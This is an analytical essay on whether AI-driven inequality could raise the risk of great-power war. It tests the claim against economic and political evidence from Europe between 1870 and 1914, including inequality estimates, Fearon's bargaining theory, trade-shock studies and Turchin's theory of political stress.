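# AI-Driven Inequality and the Risk of Great-Power War: The Evidence from 1870–1914

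## The claim, the period and how it can be tested

Europe industrialized rapidly between 1870 and 1914, then went to war. Those decades are the usual precedent for the worry that AI-driven inequality could make war more likely between great powers, the few militarily strongest states (before 1914 chiefly Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary). The argument is that a new technology makes incomes and wealth more unequal, inequality divides a country's politics, and a divided country is more likely to fight another great power. If this held before 1914, and AI widens inequality now, AI could raise the risk of such a war even without being used in weapons.

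"Inequality" in this argument means the gap in income or wealth among the people of one country. Economists usually measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 100 when one person has everything. It is easy to confuse with uneven growth between countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), for instance, uses the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI, but the warning is about gaps between countries. According to the report, there was "almost no income gap" between the world's regions in 1800, and industrialization opened one. A country can pull ahead of its neighbours while incomes at home become more equal. Inequality within countries and uneven growth between them might each make war more likely, but for different reasons.

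### Who makes the argument about AI

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, has written about both ends of the chain. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) thought AI "very likely" to increase inequality. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a whole market, and AI lets firms digitize far more products. AI also displaces middle-class jobs, and the replacement jobs pay less. As machines do more of the work, the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers) rises. Because capital ownership is more unequal than wages, this increases inequality further. Dafoe expected consequences for liberalism, democracy and globalization, which takes the argument to the middle of the chain.

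He also feared great-power war, among other catastrophes, but for reasons that do not depend on how a country divides its income. AI might give an advantage to whichever side strikes first, shift power abruptly between states, or make a crisis move too fast for humans to manage.

In a later overview, *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, Dafoe sorts the extreme risks into four clusters, with inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism in one and great-power war in another. He does connect technology to both domestic and international conflict. Technologies used across the whole economy, such as steam or electricity, create losers at home who may resist, sometimes to the point of revolution. Abroad, the rise and fall of countries and the scramble for new resources can lead to war. But he treats these as separate effects of technology and does not argue that domestic conflict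 leads to war.

Dafoe comes closest to joining these risks in a 2020 essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute, which describes a general turbulence "between countries, firms, and social groups" that breaks social bargains, lowers trust and raises the risk of a systemic war. But the essay still discusses inequality under its own heading, where he mainly fears the loss of democracy. The full chain is therefore better treated as a hypothesis that joins his risks than as a claim he made.

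An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) takes the domestic half of the claim further by applying the work of Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who study why societies break down, to the United States. It describes a country where living standards stagnate for most people, automation removes well-paid industrial jobs, and frustrated members of the elite rally popular anger behind them. By Turchin and Goldstone's count, about 75% of past societies in this position suffered some political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. That figure measures conflict within countries, not war between them, and a state busy with a revolution might well be less able to fight abroad.

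People often compare the present with 1914 without mentioning inequality. The historian Odd Arne Westad, interviewed in November 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, found the resemblance close in "too many ways for comfort". He pointed to a retreat from globalization, the emergence of new powers, nationalism and populism, and international terrorism. In his account, the driving force is that other countries are catching up with the ones that built the system. This is uneven growth between countries, so his comparison could be entirely right and still lend the inequality argument little support.

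### Europe from 1870 to 1914

Historians call the industrial growth of these decades the second industrial revolution. It added cheap steel, electricity, industrial chemistry and eventually the combustion engine to the coal, iron and textiles of the first, and Germany overtook Britain in several of the new industries. The first globalization took place over the same years, as railways, steamships and telegraphs made it cheap to move goods, people and money. Trade, migration and foreign lending all grew enormously.

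The great powers meanwhile sorted themselves into two groups. Germany and Austria-Hungary allied in 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882. France and Russia completed an alliance in 1894. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but made no binding promise to fight for either. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. The July Crisis followed, and after five weeks all of these powers except Italy were at war.

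Before 1914, Europe's great powers had not fought each other since France and Germany made peace in 1871. Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, notes that this was Europe's longest peace between great powers until the late twentieth century, and that historians have to explain it as well as the war. The peace held only among the European powers. Russia fought the Ottoman Empire in 1877 and Japan in 1904, and several of the others fought colonial wars. Mulligan attributes the peace mainly to economic ties, which for decades made a major war look ruinous. In his account, Britain and France learned to use those ties as instruments of power, while the governments that did badly out of them, in Berlin, Vienna, Rome and Saint Petersburg, turned to military means between 1911 and 1914.

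Industrialization may have made war more likely, but it cannot by itself explain why war came in 1914. Factories, fortunes and slums also existed in 1885 and 1900, during the long peace.

### War as failed bargaining

Even if a divided country is readier to fight, that does not explain why a war happens. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that can roughly foresee how it would end could agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out this puzzle, and most later work on the subject starts from that article.

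If two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10, then fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state. Neither should therefore accept less than 40. Any division that gives one state between 40 and 60, and the other the rest, leaves both better off than a war would.

If state A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cause A and B losses worth fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the combined losses from war. Military strength determines where the range lies but doesn't affect its width. If A's chance of winning were 80% and each side's losses were 10% of the prize, the peaceful divisions would give A between 70% and 90%. The weaker state would get a worse deal, but still a better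 one than fighting. Fearon makes only the mild assumptions that the prize is divisible and that neither government likes gambling for its own sake.

One reason wars still happen is hidden information. If each side in the example believes its chance of victory is 70%, each values war at 60, and no division of 100 can give both of them 60. Talking does not easily fix this, because every government gains by exaggerating its strength, and its rival knows it. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Before the war, Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Russians refused, largely because they thought Japan would not dare attack. Japanese leaders had much better intelligence about the balance of forces in the region, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply claimed to be strong, and revealing their war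 plan would have ruined it.

Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, even when both sides have full information. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its neighbour may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, Westad finds this thinking in 1914 among people who concluded that if war had to come, "it would be better that it happened now rather than later."

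An advantage to striking first creates a similar difficulty, and Dafoe sees it as one of the dangers of AI. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 58%, each state must get at least 48 to leave the other alone. The range of settlements both would accept then shrinks from 40–60 to 48–52, and it closes if the chance reaches 60%. Fearon doubted that this had ever caused a war on its own, even in 1914, but a narrow range leaves less room for other mistakes.

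The remaining possibility is that the leaders who choose war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought this mechanism "very important empirically", but he set it aside because his model treats each state as a single actor. (His own third mechanism was a prize that nobody can divide. He found it less convincing, since governments can usually add money or trade one issue for another.) Jackson and Morelli later modelled such leaders in *Political Bias and War*. They use "political bias" to mean the gap between a decision-maker's balance of risk and reward and the country's.

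The inequality argument therefore holds only if inequality, or the division it produces, makes one of these failures more likely. Showing that angry countries fight more would not be enough. The most obvious candidate is that leaders escape the costs of war. A rival may also misjudge how hard a divided country will fight, and a government that could fall next year may be unable to bind its successor.

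### Inferring causes from one war

The most obvious obstacle to testing the claim is that the period contains only one general war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Building on Fearon, he reasoned that if outsiders could tell from the visible facts that a dispute would end in war, the governments could tell too, and they would have an incentive to strike a deal. Whether a particular crisis ends in war therefore depends largely on things nobody could see. A cause may raise the odds of war considerably and still be undetectable in any single outcome.

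If the chance of a general war is 1% a year, the probability of 43 years of peace is about 65%. At 2% a year, it is about 42%. The inequality argument predicts this sort of increase in danger, but a peace as long as the one from 1871 to 1914 would be unsurprising at either level of risk.

Many things also rose together between 1870 and 1914, including steel output, literacy, newspaper sales, socialist votes, foreign lending and military spending. Any two series that climb for forty years will be strongly correlated, whether or not they are related. A strong correlation between inequality and armaments over this period would therefore be almost no evidence of a link between them.

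The choice of case is another source of bias, since people study 1914 because it ended in war. A fair test has to count peaceful cases as well as violent ones. The same unequal societies went through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912 without a general war. Sweden industrialized fast and stayed neutral. The great powers of the eighteenth century fought the Seven Years' War of 1756–63 before any of them had industrialized.

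Researchers therefore mostly test each link in the chain separately and look for larger samples. Panel data record the same measures for the same countries year after year, for example the Gini coefficient and the number of armed disputes for forty countries over fifty years. They let a researcher compare countries with each other and each country with its own past. Country fixed effects are a statistical method that uses only the comparison of each country with its own past. They remove the influence of permanent differences between countries, such as Britain's being an island, but not of anything that changes alongside inequality, such as the size of a neighbour's army.

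### Multiplying the links

Multiplying the estimates for the separate links gives the effect of the whole chain. In an invented example, AI raises a country's Gini coefficient by 5 points, each Gini point increases polarization (the movement of voters or parties towards hostile camps) by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and each point of polarization adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a great-power war. The effect of AI through this chain is 5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.1 percentage points, which would raise a yearly risk of 1% to 1.1%.

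Halving all three numbers cuts the result to an eighth, and if any one of them is zero, the result is zero. Even an excellent study of automation and wages, or of inequality and populist voting, therefore cannot establish that AI endangers peace, because it supplies only one of the three numbers to be multiplied.

The multiplication is only approximate. It assumes that each link works the same way at every level and in every country, but division might matter a great deal in a state with a rising rival next door and hardly at all elsewhere. It also leaves out ways inequality could affect the risk of war without causing division. Inequality could change who pays for the fighting or, according to the Hobson thesis, send the surplus savings of the rich abroad and draw their governments after them. Those effects would be added to the product, and each would need its own evidence.

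Another weakness in the evidence linking division to war is that most statistical studies of conflict count militarized interstate disputes, which include any threat, display or use of force between states, from a naval demonstration to the First World War. Only a small fraction of these disputes were between great powers, and fewer still grew into wars. Even a firm finding that divided countries get into more disputes would therefore be only weak evidence that division helped cause the war in 1914.

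## Industrial technology and inequality, 1870–1914

The argument starts from the claim that new technology widens inequality. The best-known evidence for this comes from Britain, but from the decades before 1870. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

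In Allen's explanation, the new machines raised the demand for capital. The rate of profit doubled, and capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. Capital owners saved and invested part of this income, and by mid-century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Capital's share then stayed roughly level until 1914. Labour's share recovered until about 1900 but slipped in the last decade before the war.

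Crafts (2020) argues in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that the pause was shorter and shallower than this. Newer estimates put the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 38%, not 46%. Crafts also adjusts wages for prices in two ways. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, such as bread, while labour's share of income depends on the prices of what they make. British manufactures like cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so wages rose faster by the second measure. On that basis, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts was writing with AI in mind, and advised economists who want a historical case of technology sharply reducing labour's share to "look elsewhere".

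Whoever is right, the pause ended about seventy years before 1914. It may still be a good guide to how AI will affect wages, but it does little to explain the causes of the First World War.

### Inequality on the eve of war

For the decades that matter, Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu (2020), in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I*, collected the surviving estimates for the main belligerents and the neutral Netherlands. These are their Gini coefficients for income:

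| Country | Earlier estimate | 1910–14 | 2005–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 57 (1860s) | 55 | 35 |
| United States | 51 (1870s) | 49 | 41 |
| Netherlands | – | 50 | 29 |
| Japan | 40 (1880s) | 47 | 32 |
| Italy | 50 (1860s) | 46 | 36 |
| Prussia | 32 (1890s) | 32 | 31 (all Germany) |
| Russia | – | 38 (1900s, European part only) | 35 |

Just before the First World War, every country except Prussia and Russia had an income Gini between 46 and 55. Britain was about as unequal as Latin American countries are today. Wealth was more concentrated than income. The richest 1% owned around 70% of wealth in Britain, 55% in France and 44% in the United States.

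Hauner and colleagues found "no general tendency toward rising or decreasing inequality" between 1860 and 1914. Japan is the clear exception, but it had almost nothing to do with the outbreak of war in Europe. Changes elsewhere were smaller. The top 1% share of French wealth grew from about 49% in the 1880s to 55%, and top incomes gained a little in Germany and Austria, while the top share of British wealth slipped to 67%. Alfani and Schifano similarly describe a "creeping increase" in wealth inequality over the nineteenth century. Hauner and colleagues nevertheless refer in their conclusion to "rising inequality within countries" before 1914, which their tables show clearly only for Japan and for French wealth.

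This is a problem for the inequality argument, because steady inequality, like the factories and slums that existed during the long peace, cannot explain the timing of the war. It could still have made every crisis more dangerous, which raises the question of whether industrial technology created the high level of inequality. The British evidence is ambiguous. One reworking of the historical data shows inequality rising for almost two centuries to a peak in the last third of the nineteenth century. Allen used the same data but grouped people differently, and found that inequality was already very high in the early 1800s and that industrialization only kept it there.

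### How historians get these figures

Nobody ran household income surveys in 1900, so most of the Ginis come from social tables, which list the groups in a society (landowners, clerks, farm labourers and so on) with the size and average income of each. The Gini then measures the gaps between groups, as if everyone within a group earned the same.

That assumption understates inequality, sometimes by a lot. If a table has only two groups, a rich 10% with half the income and everyone else with the other half, the Gini is 40. If better records then allow the poorer group to be split into 50% of the population with 15% of the income and 40% with 35%, the Gini rises to 51.5, although nobody's income has changed.

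Erfurth, Gómez León and colleagues (2026), in *Historical social tables*, ran this kind of test on real data for four countries around 1900. With detailed tables built in a similar way for each country, the Ginis were 42 for Germany, 43 for Britain, 47 for Spain and 50 for Italy. When they merged the 107 groups in Spain's table into ten, combining all property owners into one class, Spain's Gini fell to 35, and it went from the second most unequal of the four countries to the most equal.

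So the large gap between Britain and Prussia in the first table, 55 against 32, is probably due mostly to different methods. Prussia was also only part of Germany, and the years differ slightly. It would be unwise to base any theory of the Anglo-German rivalry on that gap. Methods can also change within a single country's series. The American figure for 1913 is a statistical estimate based on unemployment and the income share of the top 5%, whereas the earlier ones come from social tables. The level of a Gini could plausibly be off by ten points, and most of the changes before 1914 were smaller than that.

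Tax records, the other main source, are nearly useless for studying anyone but the rich. Even Prussia's income tax of 1891, which was broad for its time, recorded the incomes of only a little over 10% of households. Governments published the number of taxpayers in each income bracket, and researchers use these counts to estimate the income at which the top 1% begins. They assume that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any high threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold. If the top 1% begins at six times the national average income, and people above that threshold earn three times the threshold on average, then their share of all income is 6 × 3 × 1% = 18%.

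The least reliable number in this calculation is often the national average income, because it includes people who paid no tax and whose incomes must be estimated. Tax evasion is another problem, and the German records mostly omit capital gains. Estimates of wealth also depend on how officials valued houses and family firms. *Measuring Historical Inequality in Germany* (Albers, Bartels and Schaff, 2024) describes a standard correction that adds 10% to all prewar German asset values.

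Annual series are better evidence of change because they use the same method throughout. Gómez León and De Jong (2019), in *Inequality in turbulent times*, used social tables to build such series for Germany and Britain from 1900, and Gómez-León and Gabbuti (2025), in *Wars, Depression, and Fascism*, did the same for Italy and compared the results. Inequality was fairly stable in Britain and Germany before the war. In Italy it was high, but between 1901 and 1914 incomes grew fastest in the middle of the distribution. Of these four countries, only Spain saw a marked increase, and it stayed neutral. Four countries are too few to settle the question, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if rising inequality had pushed states into the war.

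### Why industrialization did not raise inequality everywhere

Industry may widen inequality because factories are easier to accumulate than land, which was the main form of wealth before industrialization. Albers and colleagues suggest this as one reason that the richest 1% of Germans owned a larger share of wealth in the industrial period than in earlier centuries. *Top Incomes in Germany, 1871-2014* (Bartels 2018), which merges the tax records of eight German states, finds that the top 1%'s share of income also rose, from 16% in 1871 to 18% in 1913. In Saxony, most of the gains at the top went to entrepreneurs in industry and trade, while large landowners, senior officials and doctors gained little.

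In a shorter essay, *Capital Returns*, Bartels reports that the top 1% share and the capital share moved closely together in this period, with a correlation above 0.8. Top incomes also rose with the number of patents per person, a rough measure of technological change. This is what we would expect if the first link holds. But shared trends prove little, and an increase of two percentage points is small for four decades of rapid industrialization.

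This may be partly because workers organized. Albers and colleagues summarize a study of Prussian regions by Bartels, Kersting and Wolf, which found that capital accumulation raised inequality but trade unions and strikes limited it.

Industrialization also moved people off the land, and the effect of this shift on inequality depended on how unequal the countryside was. German towns were more unequal than German villages, so the growth of towns tended to raise national inequality. In Sweden, farming itself was severely unequal, so workers who left it did not necessarily move somewhere more unequal. Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado (2026), in *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation*, use 232,000 individual tax returns and other records to show that agriculture's share of Swedish workers fell from 72% in 1870 to 23% in 1950, while average income grew fivefold.

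Unlike factories, cheap transport tended to reduce inequality, at least in much of Europe. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in American and Russian grain at prices that many European farms could not match. This grain invasion made wheat land less profitable, which lowered the rent its owners could charge. It also made bread cheaper, and since workers spent much of their pay on food, the same money wage bought more. Together, these effects reduced inequality where a few rich families owned the land. The economic historians Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson are the main source for this account.

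Many European farmers were peasants who owned small plots, so falling grain prices hurt people who were already fairly poor. Tariffs kept some of the cheap grain out. In the countries that exported it, the trade made land more valuable and enriched landowners. It is also unclear how much of the growth in wages came from cheap grain. Allen acknowledges its effect in Britain after 1870 but thinks capital accumulation can account for most of the long-run pattern by itself.

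Still, other evidence supports this conclusion. Bartels found that more trade was associated with a lower income share for the top 1% during German industrialization. Steamships also carried emigrants abroad, which reduced competition for work at home. Gómez-León and Gabbuti cite research that found emigration raised the pay of unskilled Italians before the war.

Different industrial technologies affected inequality in different ways. A power loom and a steamship, for example, could change the same worker's income in opposite directions. The pre-war inequality figures reflect the net effect of all these forces, which was close to zero in most of the countries that went to war.

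### The effect of war on inequality

Inequality fell a great deal in rich countries between 1914 and the 1960s. Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, and Walter Scheidel, in *The Great Leveler*, attribute much of this decline to the world wars. The fighting destroyed property, inflation wiped out the value of bonds, and governments taxed the rich heavily and nationalized some of their assets. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich*, emphasize the taxes. They argue that governments that conscripted millions of ordinary men found it hard to refuse demands that the wealthy sacrifice too.

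The First World War did not reduce inequality everywhere, or at least not immediately. In the estimates Gómez-León and Gabbuti compare, Britain's Gini fell from 44 to 36 during the war, but Germany's rose by more than 10 points and Italy's by 4. Even neutral Spain's rose, from 49 to 53, as exporters made huge profits and wages lagged behind prices. Gómez-León and Gabbuti explain these differences mainly by politics. Britain taxed owners and the wealthy more heavily, and its workers gained bargaining power. Germany and Italy paid for the war more through loans and inflation, and their arms manufacturers made large profits.

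Inequality fell later in Germany. Bartels estimates that the top 1% received 18% of income in 1913, 23% in 1917 and only 11% in the 1920s, after a revolution, hyperinflation and a rise in the top tax rate from 5% in Prussia to 60% nationally. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Inequality moves in cycles* (2018) puts the German Gini above 50 during the war and below 30 by the early 1930s.

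None of this is evidence that inequality caused the war. If war reduces inequality, inequality will be higher before wars than after them, whatever started the fighting.

The same problem affects Hauner and colleagues' observation that inequality in most of the belligerent countries was at its historical peak just before the war. In Britain, the top 1% had held about 70% of wealth since at least 1895. When a shock ends a long plateau, the last years of the plateau can easily look like a peak. If a general war had come in 1900 and had the same effect on fortunes, inequality would have appeared to peak in 1899.

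Military competition can change inequality before a war begins. In 1913 the German government levied a one-off wealth tax to enlarge its army. Albers and colleagues recommend estimates of pre-war German wealth inequality that are based partly on records of that tax. If armaments and inequality moved together before 1914, part of the reason may be that the arms race raised taxes on the rich.

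## Economic disruption and political division before 1914

National inequality barely changed in most of the countries that went to war, but industry and cheap transport affected some places much more than others. Prussian counties that grew wheat, for instance, faced a surge of American imports, while those that grew rye mostly did not. Economic historians have used these local differences to test the second link in the argument, that economic disruption leads to political division. If it does, politics should have changed more in the places that were disrupted more.

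Hard-hit places usually differ from others in several ways, which makes it hard to isolate the political effect of economic disruption. A town where factory owners are getting rich may also have more young men, more newspapers and better union organizers, any of which could raise the socialist vote. Researchers therefore often look for an instrument, meaning something that changes how much disruption a place suffers but has no other effect on its politics. The results are reliable only if the instrument has no such other effect.

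### Capital and the socialist vote

Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD), expected the growth of industrial capital to make incomes more unequal and drive workers to socialism. His opponent Eduard Bernstein thought that trade unions could win workers a better deal under capitalism, and that this practical work would win the party votes. In *Testing Marx*, Bartels, Kersting and Wolf (2023) tested both views using tax, census and election records from Prussia, which they divided into 544 counties.

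The instrument is a county's distance from rock strata that contain coal. Industry began near the coal, but as transport became cheaper and electricity spread, places further away started to catch up. Between 1895 and 1910, industrial capital grew on average about 0.8 percentage points a year faster in a county 100 kilometres further from coal. Since coal strata are of little use except to the coal industry, the distance should affect a county's politics only through industrial growth.

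Kautsky was right about inequality. In counties where capital grew one percentage point a year faster, the capital share rose by about 0.9 points more between 1895 and 1907, and the top 1%'s share of income rose by about 0.7 points more between 1895 and 1910. The effect on the top 1%'s share is large, since that share rose by only 0.9 points in the average county over the whole period.

He was wrong about the votes. The SPD gained 8 points in the average constituency between 1893 and 1912, but it gained less where capital grew faster. The instrumental-variable estimate is that each extra point of yearly capital growth lowered the party's gain by 8.7 points. That is hard to believe, because capital growth typically varied between counties by about 1.8 points, which would imply a difference of some 16 points, twice the SPD's average gain. Places far from coal may have been slow to turn socialist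 for reasons unrelated to capital growth. Without the instrument, the estimated reduction is 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Still, neither method gives any sign that capital accumulation helped the socialists.

Nor were workers getting poorer, as Kautsky's theory originally required. Between 1892 and 1901, day labourers' wages rose by 22% in the countryside and 16% in the towns. (Kautsky later said that he had meant social misery, the gap between what workers wanted and what they could afford.)

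Bernstein's view fits the evidence better. In constituencies where union membership grew by an extra 1% of the population, the SPD gained an extra 1.7 points. This is only a correlation, and people who already voted socialist may have been more likely to join a union. But it suggests that socialism grew where workers had organizations and some prospect of success, rather than out of desperation over other people's wealth.

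### Competition from American grain and German goods

The grain invasion is a better test of what happens to people who lose from economic change. Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021), in *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization*, matched Prussian records of the crops each county grew with figures for imports from the United States and Argentina. To measure each county's exposure, they divided the increase in imports of each crop among counties in proportion to the land each used to grow it, then added up the county's shares and divided by its number of workers. If wheat imports rise by 20 marks for every acre of wheat, a county with 500 acres of wheat and 1,000 workers has an exposure to wheat imports of 10 marks per worker.

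Imports might also rise because German harvests or demand changed, so Bräuer and colleagues used Italy's imports of the same crops as an instrument for Germany's. Italy was also industrializing and bought grain on the world market, so a surge of American grain into both countries probably came from changes in America or in shipping.

A typical difference in exposure was 15 marks per worker, when the average yearly wage was 635 marks. This difference cut employment growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year, from an average of 2%. Total income also grew more slowly, but income per head and the wages of rural day labourers did not fall measurably behind, and the death rate did not rise. Voters did not shift detectably towards the Conservatives, who championed tariffs, or towards the radical and often antisemitic parties further right.

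Bräuer and colleagues think this is because people moved. After 15 years, employment in the worst-hit quarter of Prussian counties was almost 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. The equivalent figure for recent trade shocks in the United States is about 8%, after 25 years. Allowing for the different periods, Prussians responded about four times as strongly. Factory jobs in the growing cities needed few special skills, and more than 30% of workers in Brandenburg, which included Berlin, came from other provinces. Many of the newcomers worked in chemicals and machinery, where German exports were doing well. Bräuer and Kersting (2024), in *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation*, added American trade data to the instrument and reached the same conclusion.

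The finding about income per head is less secure than it looks. Prussia published income tax records for 37 districts, not for individual counties, so Bräuer and colleagues assumed that average rural income was the same in every county of a district, and that average urban income was too. With this method, they could not detect whether cheap grain impoverished farmers in one county but spared those in a neighbouring county of the same district. The wage data do cover individual counties, but only for 1892 and 1901. The voting results are too imprecise to rule out that a typical shock raised or lowered the vote for either group of right-wing parties by up to about two points. Bräuer and colleagues did not test the SPD vote.

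In Britain, the competition came from Germany and hurt industrial workers. Scheve and Serlin (2021), in *The German Trade Shock and The Rise of the Neo-Welfare State*, measured it in much the same way, using the mix of 94 industries in each constituency of England and Wales in 1881. They compared each constituency with its own past, without an instrumental variable, and assumed that those more exposed to German goods would otherwise have changed like the rest. To make this assumption more plausible, they allowed manufacturing areas to change differently from other areas over time.

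In a typical decade, German imports rose by about £0.70 per worker. A rise of £1 increased the share of people whom the census listed as vagrants or unemployed by around 15%, and the share in unskilled jobs by about 1.5%. (These are proportional increases. Fewer than 1% of people were in the vagrant category to begin with.)

The effect on voting changed around 1900. From 1885 to 1900 exposed constituencies moved slightly towards the Conservatives, if they moved at all. Between 1900 and 1910 a £1 rise in exposure reduced the Conservative vote by about 2 points, and most of that went to the Liberals. The loss was still 1.8 points when Scheve and Serlin compared only constituencies whose Conservative vote had followed the same trend before 1900. The Liberals had by then taken up social reform, and in office they introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911. In constituencies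 that faced more German competition, Liberal candidates wrote more about social reform and labour exchanges in their election leaflets. Local newspapers there also began to write more about "unemployment" relative to "vagrancy" and "pauperism", perhaps because it was hard to blame workers for losing their jobs to German competition.

This was a fairly moderate response. Voters who suffered from German competition moved towards the Liberals, who supported free trade, and away from the Conservatives, who had won the 1900 election on an imperialist platform and were now considering tariffs. But Conservative candidates in exposed constituencies referred more often to immigrants, "aliens" and Jews, and a Conservative government had restricted immigration in 1905. The disruption seems to have made voters more receptive to both welfare and xenophobia, though welfare won more votes. The outcome might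 have been different if the Liberals had offered these voters nothing.

### What strikers wanted

The reasons for strikes matter, even though strikes themselves look like the most direct evidence of a divided society. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) studied the spread of electricity through 2,470 Swedish parishes in the early twentieth century, when Sweden was one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrial world. The Swedish state had built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east and connected them with a power line, so some parishes got electricity early only because they lay on the route. In 1900, these parishes had been similar to the rest of the country in workforce size and roughly similar in how often people went on strike.

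After the power line arrived, strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. The true increase in strikes may be larger, because Molinder and colleagues added one to every count before taking logarithms, which shrinks percentage changes when most parishes have no strikes. Most of the increase was in strikes for higher pay. Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by only about 3%. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the whole dataset that openly tried to block new technology.

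The labour force in these parishes also grew by about 11%, with more medium-skilled jobs and a smaller share of people in farming. Farm workers, whom electric threshing could replace, did not strike noticeably more. The extra strikes came from workers in industry and services, where demand for labour was rising. So electricity increased conflict mainly by giving workers more bargaining power. The evidence for this is weaker within individual sectors, where the difference between the two types of strike could be due to chance. The data run to 1920, so some of the strikes took place during or after the war.

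New machines have provoked violence elsewhere. Molinder and colleagues contrast Sweden with the Captain Swing riots of the 1830s, when English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the machines did cause unrest, and caused more of it where labourers were poor and had few other jobs available. Together with the Prussian evidence, this suggests that the availability of other work matters more than the technology itself.

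Strikes might also reduce division by making incomes more equal. Using a list of every strike in Prussia from 1899 to 1905, Bartels and colleagues found that the top 1% received a smaller share of income in counties and years with more successful strikes. They write that a 10% increase in successful strikes went with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points. But their coefficient is −0.144 on the logarithm of the number of strikes, which implies a fall of about 0.014 points (0.144 × ln(1.1)). Even doubling the number of successful strikes would lower the top share, which averaged 12.4%, by only 0.1 points. The effect also faded within about two years. Unions may have done a good deal for workers' wages and for the SPD, but on these figures, strikes alone did little to limit inequality.

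### The case for a link

Many historians of Germany have argued that economic losers, mostly farmers, did turn to aggressive nationalism. Alexander Gerschenkron, writing during the Second World War, blamed grain tariffs for preserving the power of the Junkers, the landowning nobility of eastern Prussia, and with it an authoritarian political system. Later work has concentrated on the Agrarian League, which estate owners founded in 1893, when the government was lowering grain tariffs in a series of trade treaties. By 1914 the League had more than 300,000 members, many of them small farmers. It combined demands for tariff protection with nationalism and antisemitism. Historians still disagree about whether the nobles duped the small farmers or the farmers were defending their own interests.

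Prussian election results fit poorly with this account. If cheap grain turned farmers into nationalists, the counties that grew the most exposed crops should have swung to the right compared with other farming counties. Bräuer and colleagues repeated their analysis using falling grain prices instead of imports, in case the damage came before the imports did, and their main results stayed the same. The Conservative vote was declining in the average constituency.

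But the Agrarian League could matter without winning many new voters, because it could put pressure on candidates whom farmers already supported, and its leaders had friends at court and in the army. Its core supporters also grew rye, which American competition hardly touched, so a comparison based on American grain may not capture their grievances well. Bartels and colleagues found that the richest people in East Prussia had low incomes by the standards of the industrial elite further west, even though land there was extremely concentrated. This helps the historians' case, because an old ruling class that was losing its economic position had an obvious reason to hold on to its political one, and some historians think it used nationalism to do so.

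Peter Turchin's *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023) set out a more general theory of how inequality leads to conflict. When wages lag behind the rest of the economy, the gains go to employers and owners, and more people become rich. They and their children compete for positions of power, such as parliamentary seats and senior government posts, but the number of these positions hardly grows. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The disappointed candidates have the money and skills to organize a discontented public, and a state short of money and trust struggles to resist them.

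Turchin turns this into an index by multiplying three quantities:

Political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilization potential rises when wages fall relative to output per person, more people live in cities, and more of them are in their twenties. Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling two of them quadruples the stress, and low wages may cause very little stress in a state with a united elite and sound finances. This could explain why studies of a single factor, such as capital accumulation, find no effect on politics.

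Pre-war Germany only partly fits the theory. Its cities were growing fast, but wages were not falling far behind. Day labourers' pay rose by about 2.2% a year in the countryside and 1.7% in the towns, while labour income per head in the average Prussian county grew by about 2.2% a year. Turchin's most detailed modern evidence comes from the United States, which was not involved in the crisis of 1914. His count of riots, lynchings and other political violence there peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. In *End Times*, he treats Britain as having escaped revolution in the decades before 1870, partly because millions emigrated. This agrees fairly well with Bräuer and colleagues' findings on migration within Prussia.

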